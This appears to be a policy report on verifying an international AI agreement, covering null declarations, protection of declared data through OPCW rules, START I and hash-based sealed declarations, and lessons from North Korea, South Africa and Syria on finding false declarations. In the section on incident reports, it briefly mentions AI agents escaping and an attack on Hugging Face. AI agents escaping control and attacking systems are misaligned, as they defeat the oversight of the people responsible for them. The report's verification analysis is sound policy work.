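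A company that sold its only large cluster in March 2025 and planned no large training runs would have filed its first affirmation by 15 July 2025 and its seventh by 15 January 2027. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), it could then have stopped filing until it again carried out or planned a reportable activity. Seven quarters is perhaps long enough to tell whether a company has left the business or is only between training runs.

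The Federal Register introduction describes the seven reports differently, as statements that the company has no additions, updates or changes to its last report. That makes them no-change returns, which can conflict with no-activity returns. A company that has just sold its cluster has no activity but does have a change to report, while one still running the same cluster has activity but perhaps no change. An AI agreement should have separate boxes for "no activity" and "no change".

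The department could have used these affirmations to keep track of companies it already knew, but not to find a new developer that had crossed the threshold without reporting it. The burden would have been small because few companies would have had to file.

### What nulls would do to a search

Suppose 195 states join an AI agreement. Thirty-five declare sites, 155 have nothing to declare and five conceal sites. If states with nothing to declare may stay silent, inspectors face 160 silent states, of which five, or about 3 per cent, are concealing sites. An agency with enough staff to look closely at 15 of the 160 each year, chosen at random, would on average pick one concealing state every two years.

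Now suppose the agreement requires null declarations and 130 of the 155 honest states file them. If the five concealers stay silent, they make up 17 per cent of the 30 silent states. If a check always finds a hidden site, the same 15 checks would catch two or three of the concealers in the first year.

States that are hiding sites can also predict that the agency will check silent states, and file false null declarations to avoid this. If all five do so, the agency will have 135 null declarations, five of them false, and 25 silent states that have only missed a deadline. If it used its 15 checks on the silent states, it would find no hidden sites.

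A government's choice would probably depend on how many others filed. With *n* honest nulls and five silent concealers, the concealers' share of the silent states is

5 ÷ (160 − *n*).

| Honest nulls filed | Silent states | Share hiding a site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 3% |
| 50 | 110 | 5% |
| 100 | 60 | 8% |
| 130 | 30 | 17% |
| 150 | 10 | 50% |
| 155 | 5 | 100% |

The first 100 honest null declarations raise the share from 3 to 8 per cent, and the next 50 raise it to 50 per cent. A duty that most states ignore is therefore almost useless for narrowing a search. If honest states filed at the rate of the voluntary chemical nulls, about one in nine, the resulting 17 nulls would leave the share between 3 and 4 per cent. At the Arms Trade Treaty's rate of 68 per cent, 105 nulls would raise it to 9 per cent.

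If nearly every government filed a declaration, one hiding a facility would risk suspicion by not filing, so it would have a strong reason to file a false declaration. Inspectors would then have a signed statement to test, and to use as evidence if they found the site. Some governments might also hesitate to lie, because an official would have to sign the statement and anyone in the ministry who knew about the site would know it was false.

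### Objections

The burden on states is the least troubling objection. A null declaration is short, and most of the work goes into the first search for declarable sites. A small government might still struggle with that search, but an AI agency could offer the kind of help that the OPCW already gives its members through training courses and direct consultations. Filing can also benefit the state. Tanzman and Kellman argue that a government with a good record of declarations may be able to answer another state's suspicions without a challenge inspection. A country with a large new data centre for its banks, for example, might find it useful to have a detailed null declaration on file.

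The objection is much stronger for companies. If every company with nothing to declare had to say so, officials would receive millions of forms from businesses such as bakeries and law firms, and would have no time to read them. Only companies that own a substantial number of AI chips should have to file.

Reporting fatigue is a problem at the UN Register, and better forms have not solved it. The growth in biological reports suggests that fatigue isn't inevitable, but that growth took nearly four decades. Missing forms also take up the agency's time. In the example with 105 honest nulls, 50 innocent states would be overdue along with the five concealers. The OPCW could contact eight states individually and ask about activities it already knew of, but holding 55 such conversations a year with governments that had never declared anything would be much harder.

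Critics could also say that a world map with 135 countries marked "none" would be falsely reassuring. The worked case supports them. When all five concealers lie, 3.7 per cent of nulls come from a state with a hidden site, slightly more than the 3.1 per cent of silent states that had one before nulls existed. An agency should therefore not take a state off its list just for filing a bare null, but it could reasonably lower its suspicion after checking the search that a null describes.

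Unclear triggers would cause honest mistakes. The American proposal did not specify the numerical precision at which to measure computing power, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have signed a null declaration in good faith and still have been in breach under the government's interpretation. If such mistakes were common, an inspector who found a false null declaration would learn little about the owner's intentions.

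Including figures in a null declaration solves most of this problem. If the owner writes that it has 70,000 H100s and is below the threshold at 16-bit precision, officials can see at once that they and the owner disagree about the rule, and that the owner hasn't hidden anything. A company that operates two groups of chips with a slow link between them should describe both groups and the link, so that the government can decide whether they are one cluster.

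### Who should file, and how often?

An agreement could use one or more of the designs in the table. The numbers of forms are for the invented case of 195 states.

| Design | Forms to expect | What inspectors gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state without a site, once | 160 in the first year | Every government has to search | Out of date within a year or two |
| Every state without a site, every year | 160 a year | A fresh statement each year | Many late forms, nearly all innocent |
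| Suppliers and large chip owners, every year | One for each company | Early sight of sites approaching the trigger | Misses chips that never passed through a reporting company |
| Everyone else, only on change | None until a state plans a site | Notice from honest newcomers | Silence can again mean anything |

The best arrangement combines three of these options. Every state without a site would file an initial declaration saying so, suppliers and large chip owners would file annual returns, and everyone else would report any changes. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that nearly every government will eventually file once. Annual forms from every state would add less, because most governments have few AI chips to report, and the agency would spend much of its time sending reminders.

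A "large" owner could be one with at least 100 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 1,000 that make a site declarable. The chemical treaty has the same ratio between its declaration and inspection thresholds for Schedule 2 plants. A hospital with 24 chips would file nothing, while a company with 600 would report where they were and state that it had no declarable site. The government would therefore know about the company well before it reached 1,000. It would use these returns to prepare its annual declaration or null declaration.

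A company's statement that it has nothing to declare needs one safeguard. Suppose three companies each keep 400 H100s in the same rented building. Each can truthfully say that it owns fewer than 1,000 chips, yet the building contains 1,200. Each company's statement should therefore list the address of every group of chips it owns, and the building's operator should have to report the total.

Chip makers and server assemblers would report their sales by country every quarter, even when they exported none, so the agency could see where chips went. If these reports showed 3,000 H100-equivalents going to a country whose government had told the agency that its largest site had 640, the agency could ask that government to search again without waiting for it to report a change.

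States with no large chip owners would have to give notice as soon as they approved or learned of plans for a declarable site, as the revised small quantities protocol requires for nuclear facilities. If they waited until the chips arrived, it would be too late to arrange a first visit.

The agreement also has to set when a null declaration expires. The UN Register's three years would be too long for AI. If training methods improved threefold each year, 1,000 H100s at the end of that period could do work that needed 27,000 at the start. The agency would probably lower the trigger in the meantime, and a government that had truthfully declared nothing at a trigger of 1,000 chips might have a facility to declare at 300. Each time the agency lowers the trigger, existing null declarations should therefore lapse, and governments should have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to search again at the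 new level.

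## What would a declaration give away, and how can it be protected?

A useful null declaration names a country's largest computing site and gives its chip count. That would help an inspector but could also help a saboteur, and a full declaration gives away much more. The OPCW (2008), in its guidance for governments that report on chemicals, tells officials to consider how much damage a disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give somebody else. Drafters can ask both questions about each entry for site 147, the fictional data centre where Ridgeway Compute runs 100,000 H100s, mostly for Larkin AI.

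### What each entry gives away

Declaring a site's location would help an enemy target it in a war. If a country does most of its large training at ten sites, an enemy with the list and the site plans would know which substations to hit. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes the same problem in talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites, but for North Korea this could mean handing over a target list before it knew whether the talks would succeed.

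Declaring capacity and schedules would reveal strategy. A competitor that read Larkin's plan to use 60,000 chips for 90 days from May 2027 could expect a new model soon after July, estimate how much computing went into it, and bring forward its own release. A foreign government could learn from the entries on chip types and networks where the country's computing has bottlenecks and how much of it could be switched to a military project.

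Code and training data are trade secrets, since a rival could use them to copy a better training method. Test results can also be state secrets. A thief could use Larkin 4's high hacking score to decide which model to steal, and an early incident report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

Other entries give away very little. Ridgeway's neighbours know that the building exists, and its electricity supplier knows how much power it uses.

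### Three kinds of reader

Publishing an entry does the most lasting damage, because nobody can take it back. A leak from the receiving body may reach only one foreign intelligence service, but that service could get every member state's secrets at once. A rival state may also read the declaration lawfully because the treaty entitles it to, and better security or stricter secrecy agreements at the receiving body would not prevent this.

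Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states can lawfully read their rivals' declarations. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to routinely send members each other's initial and annual declarations. If a state puts its declaration in the highest secrecy class, other members still receive it but must handle it more carefully. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, by contrast, forbids the agency to pass a state's information to other states, with narrow exceptions.

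An AI agreement between the United States and China might not be able to copy the IAEA, because each government would probably want to see the evidence for itself. Scher and colleagues support independent checking by both countries in their draft. They list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks, but accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

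### Why more checking can make agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) starts from an imagined agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size before it begins. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, assumes that both countries want to avoid being surprised and that neither expects a small lead to last. A leading country that thought its lead would be decisive would have no reason to give warning.

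To check that an American training run stayed within its declared size, China might ask for chip inventories, network details, records of how busy the chips were, and information about the training job. These records would also show which sites do national-security work and how the developer organises its training. The United States might therefore offer only monthly totals, which would leave China less certain that the run was as declared.

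Better analysis could help China detect a false total, but it could also help China work out things the United States never meant to disclose, especially by combining the totals with satellite photographs, hiring and published research. The United States would have to consider what future software might extract from records China had kept, so it might offer even less. Officials in Beijing who disliked the agreement could then cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, which would give the United States more reason to fear spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement less likely.

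He draws on the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than seismological judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Nobody has tested Daley's argument against a real AI agreement. Governments can stop the cycle by settling on a level of access and keeping to it, as the United States and the Soviet Union later did for long-range nuclear weapons. The argument explains why such a settlement is difficult, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

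### A list of sites and a record of use

The argument is much weaker for a bare list of large sites. A data centre that draws 125 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites, so listing it would reveal little to a rival that it couldn't find out itself. Better image analysis would help find undeclared buildings, but it wouldn't help a rival learn much more from a declared address.

There are two exceptions. First, a rival may not know where small or military sites are. Second, inspectors checking that the list is complete may ask to enter an undeclared building that is secret for some other reason, such as a codebreaking centre. The government would then have to choose, as Daley describes, between exposing the centre and leaving doubt about the list.

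His argument holds for records of use. If Larkin's monthly share of chip-hours for training jumped from 20 to 60 per cent, a rival would know a large run had begun. If the share stayed high ten days longer than planned, the rival might guess something had gone wrong. An annual figure would hide most of this but also be less useful to an inspector.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that this would work for large computing sites against a hostile state.

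Under the agreement Daley imagines, no filter can protect the start date of a planned run, because the secret date is itself the warning the other side is supposed to receive. The United States would disclose its dates only in exchange for China's. Governments that think this reveals too much could begin with the list of sites and add records of use later.

Baker and colleagues mainly want to stop the theft of models, data and code, and would prefer developers to make their declarations through technology that keeps these confidential. That would protect Larkin's most valuable secrets, but a rival could learn from Larkin's schedule without stealing anything.

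### How the chemical inspectors handle secrets

The OPCW (2017) confidentiality policy has three classes of information, based on whether disclosure would be prejudicial, cause substantial damage or cause serious damage. The declaring state classifies its own information. The top class normally includes site plans, details of industrial processes, and lists of customers with the amount each one bought. A factory can keep these papers locked up on site and show them to inspectors only during a visit, so they could not be stolen from the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

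Under the annex, inspectors must request only the information they need and must not record unrelated things they happen to see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read confidential information about activities in its territory.

During a visit, the host can tell inspectors which equipment, papers or areas are sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Negotiators call this managed access. At site 147, Ridgeway might cover the screens of its smaller customers and let inspectors choose which racks to count. But it could not close a whole hall without offering other evidence, because a state that protects a secret must still demonstrate compliance. The OPCW policy also forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

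These rules would protect an AI company's documents better than its ideas. An inspector who saw how Larkin had arranged a training run could take that knowledge to a competitor without taking any notes, and the competitor might pay her several times her salary. The OPCW can discipline staff who break the rules, and in serious cases its director-general can waive their immunity from prosecution. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable training method could not claim compensation from it.

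An AI agreement could reduce this risk by barring inspectors from working for AI developers for a few years after they leave. Inspectors would have to be paid enough to accept this restriction.

### Site coordinates under START I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. It let each side publish the weapons data in the main exchange, along with photographs. The two governments put geographic coordinates and site diagrams in a separate agreement, which neither could publish without the other's consent.

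The site coordinates and diagrams were kept from the public because the Soviet Union wanted them secret. The coordinates of American sites were normally unclassified, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, an American commentary on the treaty. The US Senate, which had to approve the treaty, did receive the coordinates and diagrams.

This arrangement governed what was published. The rival government still got the coordinates, although the two sides gave most of them only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, or roughly a mile. Rounding would do little to hide a large data centre today, because anyone with a satellite photograph could pick out the building. The site diagram deserves more protection than the coordinates, since it may show how to get in and what to damage.

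START I also set rules for releasing later notifications, listed in the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). Neither side could publish a notice that it had lost a missile in an accident. Either side could publish a notice that the other had destroyed a missile silo, but only three months after the work ended. The same delay applied to notices about moving mobile missiles, and the side that sent the notice could then extend the secrecy. Exact coordinates stayed secret throughout.

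Delayed disclosure would suit completed training runs. Six months after Larkin finishes a run, the run's dates and FLOP would be much less useful to a competitor, but researchers could still compare them with the site's capacity.

### A sealed declaration, step by step

Philippe and colleagues propose a way for a state to declare everything at once but reveal it one site at a time. It relies on a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that Larkin gave for its older model, but calculated from a message. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a hash as a value that only the original message produces and that nobody can use to recover the message.

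Suppose a country divides its map into four squares and writes an entry for each one, including the empty ones. It adds a long random number to each entry and then calculates the entry's fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters, while a real one might have 64.

| Square | Sealed entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 H100s, and a random number | a3f1 |
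| B | No site, and a random number | 07c9 |
| C | 5,000 H100s, and a random number | d52e |
| D | No site, and a random number | 91b4 |

1. The country joins the fingerprints for A and B and calculates a fingerprint of the pair, 5be2. It does the same for C and D and gets c680.
2. It joins 5be2 and c680 and calculates one last fingerprint, e81d. In January it gives the other side only these four characters.
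3. In June the other side sees a large new building in square C and asks about it.
4. The country opens C's entry, including the random number. It also supplies D's fingerprint, 91b4, and the fingerprint for the A and B pair, 5be2.
5. The other side calculates C's fingerprint, joins it to 91b4 to get c680, and joins that to 5be2. The result is e81d, so the country must have declared the site in January.

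The other side has learned nothing about A, B or D. If the country had entered "no site" for C, it would have had to accept a special inspection of the building, and any large cluster inside would have proved the January declaration false.

The random numbers stop the other side from guessing the entries. Without them, it could calculate fingerprints for "1 H100", "2 H100s" and so on until one matched, which would take a laptop a few seconds. The other side can also supply its own random number for the country to include, which proves that the country wrote the entries after receiving that number.

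Philippe and colleagues apply the method to North Korea, using a grid of 151,200 squares, each about a mile across, and expecting 100 to 200 sites. Their plan assumes that North Korea would freeze production and stop moving weapons between sites. But AI chips move and data centres grow, so a country would have to file a new sealed declaration at least every quarter.

A country can also seal a false declaration, and the fingerprint proves only that the declaration hasn't changed since. Inspectors can't compare sealed chip counts with sales records or electricity bills. A rival could ask about one map square after another until it had the whole map, so the agreement should require some evidence for each question. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which proposes a digital "Warhead Passport", claims that modern cryptography can enforce treaty rules while preserving secrecy.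 Sealed declarations alone can't do that, because someone still has to visit the building to check what was declared.

The cryptography could weaken too. Researchers eventually found two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older hash method. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several methods, so that the seal holds as long as one of them does, and resealing the records if doubts arise.

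For AI, sealing the records of use would be more valuable than sealing the locations of large sites, which satellites can find. Ridgeway could file a fingerprint of its job logs every day. If the electricity figures looked wrong, an inspector could choose three days in October and read the logs for those days at the site. Ridgeway could not rewrite the logs at that point, because they would no longer match the fingerprints. To deceive her, it would have had to falsify them at the time, without knowing which days she would choose. Anyone who stole the filings from the receiving body would get only a few pages of meaningless characters.

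### Who should see what

| Who can read it | Entries for a site like 147 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Site number, operator, town, opening date, range of capacity, yearly electricity use; large completed runs after six months; incidents after repairs |
| Receiving body | Exact location, chips by type, network, large tenants, use of chip-hours, planned runs and tests, test scores, new incidents |
| Inspectors at the site | Detailed plans, code, training data, job logs, full test records, names of small customers |

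The public might see a military site's capacity only as part of a national total. The receiving body would tell other governments whether a site's declaration was in order, without passing on the details. If the agreement was meant to give warning of large runs, governments would also have to receive the planned dates of each other's runs.

The best argument for publishing more is that outsiders can find mistakes. An electrician who has worked in a large data centre can notice that it is missing from a list only if the list is public. Publication also makes it harder for two governments to ignore each other's violations to avoid a dispute. Some of the information is already public. For example, news reports gave the chip count, power supply and new tenant of Colossus 1.

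Incident reports are a harder case. If OpenAI had published its sighting of escaped agents in May 2026, Hugging Face might have known where to look when the attack came in July. But a detailed report could also have shown criminals how to exploit the same flaws. Publishing a short warning at once and the technical details after the flaws are fixed would give potential victims most of the benefit.

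The secrecy of declared information should also expire. Under the OPCW policy, a state's information stays classified indefinitely unless the state sets a limit or later agrees to release it. An AI agreement could instead make each entry held by the receiving body public after two years unless the declarant gave a reason to keep it secret. Larkin could still protect the site's network plan, but it would have trouble justifying secrecy for the starting date of a two-year-old training run.

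## How are false and incomplete declarations found?

Inspectors need a way to tell when a declaration is wrong, however much of it stays secret. They mostly compare its figures with each other and with outside evidence, such as laboratory analyses or electricity records. In North Korea, South Africa and Syria, they had to do this for the whole country, with very different results.

### North Korea's plutonium

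North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the IAEA received its initial report on 4 May. The report listed the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, when it obtained a small amount from a small reactor's damaged fuel rods. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, described what followed in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

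Inspectors could test the claim that there had been only one round of separation. The mix of plutonium isotopes (variants of the element with different masses) in used fuel depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Plutonium from one batch should therefore match the waste from that batch, and both should match the reactor's operating history.

By July 1992, inspectors had found that their samples of North Korea's declared plutonium and its waste didn't match. The waste indicated that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium indicated that there was waste inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the two to "two gloves which don't match". The analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times instead of once, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

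The agency looked for the missing waste because it would be much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram produced about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 100 grams would leave 20 cubic metres, and ten kilograms would leave 2,000, enough to fill most of an Olympic swimming pool.

In September 1992 North Korea let two agency officials see a building near the plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment inside. Satellite photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. Other photographs showed that somebody was burying what looked like a waste store, and had removed its road and planted trees. The officials also visited another site that month, found it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and dropped it from their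 enquiries.

North Korea's explanation, in a paper published by the United Nations (1995), was that its scientists had poured solution from a plutonium experiment into the waste tank in 1975. It also said that inspectors had admitted they might have miscalculated. Blix confirmed that his hosts had told him about a 1970s experiment that separated a few grams of plutonium. The solution could explain some odd waste, but North Korea refused to allow samples from the two suspected waste stores, which would have helped to test its account.

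On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally asked North Korea for a special inspection, meaning access beyond routine visits. It had never used this power for an undeclared site. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency's board looked at the photographs in a closed session and backed the request. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

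The board declared North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the breach was refusing access, so the board didn't have to prove that hidden plutonium existed. But the refusal also left open whether North Korea had hidden plutonium. Almost ten years later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

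Inspectors could use samples to challenge North Korea's declaration because it included a date, a source of fuel and a number of separations. If North Korea had written only that the plant was for "research on used fuel", the samples would not have contradicted it.

### South Africa's records

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared the nuclear material it held at the end of that month. A pilot plant at Pelindaba had made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989, and the IAEA had to judge whether South Africa had declared all of it.

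The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains how the agency's team calculated a balance of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Enrichment splits uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235 and a large remainder with little of it, but the total amount of uranium-235 stays the same.

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kg of uranium-235. It makes 500 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 450 kg of uranium-235. The other 261 kg should be in the remaining 99.5 tonnes, at a concentration of 0.26 per cent. If the staff recorded 0.20 per cent by mistake, 62 kg would seem to be missing, which is enough for two bombs.

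The real balance also showed an apparent discrepancy. The team thought poor measurement of the depleted remainder might explain it, since the plant's managers considered it nearly worthless and had no formal programme for measuring it. But a state that had hidden some uranium could have given the same explanation.

The team therefore checked the declared output against records of the uranium entering and leaving the plant, transfers to other plants, the stages in operation and, from 1980, electricity use. These records were consistent with each other and with the declared production over 15 years. The team also analysed samples of the uranium.

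Safeguards agreements require states to keep these records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. A speaker in training material from PNNL, an American government laboratory, says that the agency could assess completeness only because South Africa had kept them. An AI agreement would need a retention period longer than five years for inspectors to be able to check the history of a site that had been running for ten.

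South Africa also let the team into every place it asked to see, including an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert that the agency itself had picked. But South Africa would not name the suppliers of some imported uranium, so the team could not examine the shipping documents. In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, which is weaker than saying that it was complete.

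Six months later President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had run a programme to build seven nuclear bombs and had since dismantled it. The IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its team, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *在南非的核查*, an article in the agency's bulletin.

The revelation did not show that the declaration was false. According to the PNNL speaker, South Africa had melted the uranium from its bombs into ingots and declared it with the rest. The agency had asked what material South Africa had, so South Africa did not need to say what the material had been part of. For the same reason, an AI declaration needs its entries on past training runs and older models as well as its chip count.

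### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after the sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 27 production facilities and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities and of all the declared chemicals taken out of the country in 2014.

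None of this showed that Syria had declared everything. An OPCW team began to question the declaration in 2014, and Bashar al-Assad's government amended it repeatedly. One correction can be a sign of honesty, but if a government keeps correcting its declaration after inspectors ask questions, they have reason to wonder whether it has left out anything else.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) reports that only seven of the 26 issues raised since 2014 had been resolved. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that the OPCW could not verify.

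In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) calls the suspension unprecedented.

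After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government began to give OPCW inspectors access. The OPCW had information about more than 100 locations that might have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. The evidence suggested that at least four of these locations should perhaps have been declared.

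Evidence can disappear even when a government is cooperating. Someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo after the OPCW had learned of them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. An AI agreement should therefore require operators to leave equipment in place once inspectors have asked about it.

In early May 2026, inspectors visited several undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The weapons included a type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

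Syria amended its declaration three times in June, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). The foreign minister told reporters that the government had added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs found in May, which had been designed for chemical agents but never filled.

The investigation was still under way in late November. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members that a team had just identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). A Syrian minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. According to Defence24's account of the August destruction, 19 issues were still open.

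The OPCW had known since 2014 that Syria's figures had gaps, but it took 12 years and a change of government to find these bombs and rockets. Without access to the sites, inspectors would probably not have found the weapons much sooner, even with better analysis of the declaration.

### Counting chips across a country

Inspectors could start with a national balance of AI chips, like the one for uranium-235. Suppose suppliers report sending a country 400,000 H100-equivalents. Its declared sites hold 370,000, smaller owners report 10,000, and documents show that 8,000 have been exported or destroyed. That leaves 12,000 unaccounted for.

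Whether a gap of 12,000 chips is suspicious depends on how accurate the records are. An error of 2 per cent in the shipment total, or 8,000 chips, would be too small to explain the gap, but an error of 5 per cent, or 20,000 chips, could explain all of it. A gap of this size matters because 12,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months.

If suppliers record the serial number and buyer of each chip, the agency can identify the missing 12,000 and ask the buyers about them. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace if suppliers had not kept such records.

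A few inspectors at each plant that assembles AI servers could also count the machines leaving it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and checked every truck that left.

### Finding the buildings

The missing chips would need about 15 megawatts if they were all running. Suppose they are in three undeclared clusters of 4,000 chips, each drawing 5 megawatts, and that 397 other undeclared buildings in the country, mostly factories and ordinary data centres, each draw as much power. Suppose also that inspectors have a test, based on patterns of electricity use, that correctly flags 90 per cent of AI clusters but wrongly flags 5 per cent of other buildings.

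On average the test would flag about 23 buildings, 20 of which would not contain a cluster. If inspectors then applied a second, equally accurate test to the flagged buildings, such as an analysis of cooling equipment in satellite photographs, three or four would remain, two or three of which would contain a cluster. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but a cryptocurrency mine might be flagged by both because it uses power steadily and needs a lot of cooling.

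These accuracy figures are invented. No inspectorate has yet tried such tests on a whole country. The Lowy Institute cites early results on electricity use, but they concern telling training apart from other computing, not finding AI clusters among factories. Scher and colleagues' rougher estimates place a cluster of 4,000 H100s between a size that is probably fairly easy to find and one where the difficulty is unclear.

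Old satellite photographs are worth keeping because a building may be easier to understand during construction than once it is finished, as with the hidden storey at Yongbyon. An agency could start archiving them before the agreement took effect.

Protecting this kind of observation in the agreement's text would also help. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data, ten treaty provisions forbid interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in agreements between two states. An AI agreement among many states would therefore need to extend a rule that has so far protected mainly the two superpowers.

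### Checking inside a site

Inspectors can establish what is in a building on the day they visit. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 eight-chip servers. If four inspectors each check one server every two minutes, they need 13 eight-hour days to check them all.

They can learn most of what they need from a random sample. If a share *p* of the servers differs from the declaration and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one that differs is

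1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Inspectors who check 299 servers have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a false entry that affects 1 per cent of the machines, and the check takes about two and a half hours. If the false entry affects 5 per cent of the machines, checking 59 servers gives them the same chance. The same formula applies to job logs, from which inspectors can choose jobs to rerun.

Inspectors can learn little from a visit about what the chips did last year, so they also need records of use. How accurate those records must be depends on the size of the site. The table shows how much of a year's available chip-hours each training run would take, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

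| H100s at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 80% | More than a year's supply |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

If inspectors can account for computing to within 1 per cent, they can rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the smallest site but not at the others. At the largest site, a 1 per cent error over a year could hide a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Monthly accounts with the same percentage error would reduce the amount that could be hidden to about 10²⁴ FLOP in any one month. Large sites therefore need more frequent accounts, as well as more visits.

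Billing meters usually measure electricity to within about 1 per cent, but estimating computing from electricity use adds more error, so inspectors would also need the job logs and invoices.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can supply information that no meter records, such as why a hall was built or who gave an order. But nobody can quantify the error in an interview, and a witness may misremember or have a grudge.

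Interviews are most useful for checking completeness, because a tip can lead inspectors to a building that appears in no declaration. A cluster of 4,000 chips needs builders, electricians and technicians, and any of them might know its address. The agency should treat a tip as a reason to inspect a site, and base its findings on what inspectors see there. A wrong tip wastes one visit, as it did at the second site in North Korea.

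An agreement should require states to protect people from dismissal and prosecution for speaking to the agency. Inspectors should also be able to interview staff without a manager in the room. A technician who knows that 5,000 chips arrived in March is unlikely to mention it while her employer insists that none did.

### Time to correct mistakes

Blix told the Security Council that errors in states' reports are common and that the IAEA normally clears them up by looking more closely. An AI agency would find many errors too. Suppose Ridgeway, the fictional operator of site 147, declares 100,000 chips and inspectors count 99,400. If the other 600 are in a repair shop and their serial numbers match, a corrected form should be enough.

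A declarant could have 30 days to correct an error after discovering it, with no penalty if it did so before anyone asked. If inspectors asked first, it would have to supply evidence with the corrected figure. The agency should keep every version of a declaration so that it can see whether a declarant tends to correct mistakes unprompted or only after inspectors find them.

A new government or owner should get a fresh chance to correct what it inherited. Syria recovered its suspended rights on 9 July 2026, about a month after it began to amend Assad's declaration. The 2021 decision to suspend them had required Syria to complete every outstanding measure first, but in November 2025 the members let the Executive Council take partial progress into account. Restoring the rights gave up some pressure on Syria while 19 issues were still open, but withholding them would have kept punishing the new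 government, which was showing inspectors the weapons, because Assad's government had hidden them.

### Penalties for false statements

Penalties did not get North Korea or Syria to meet their inspectors' demands. North Korea responded to pressure by announcing it would leave the treaty, and Assad's government still did not declare what it had hidden after losing its vote in the OPCW. A government willing to build secret weapons may not care much about voting on an international body's budget.

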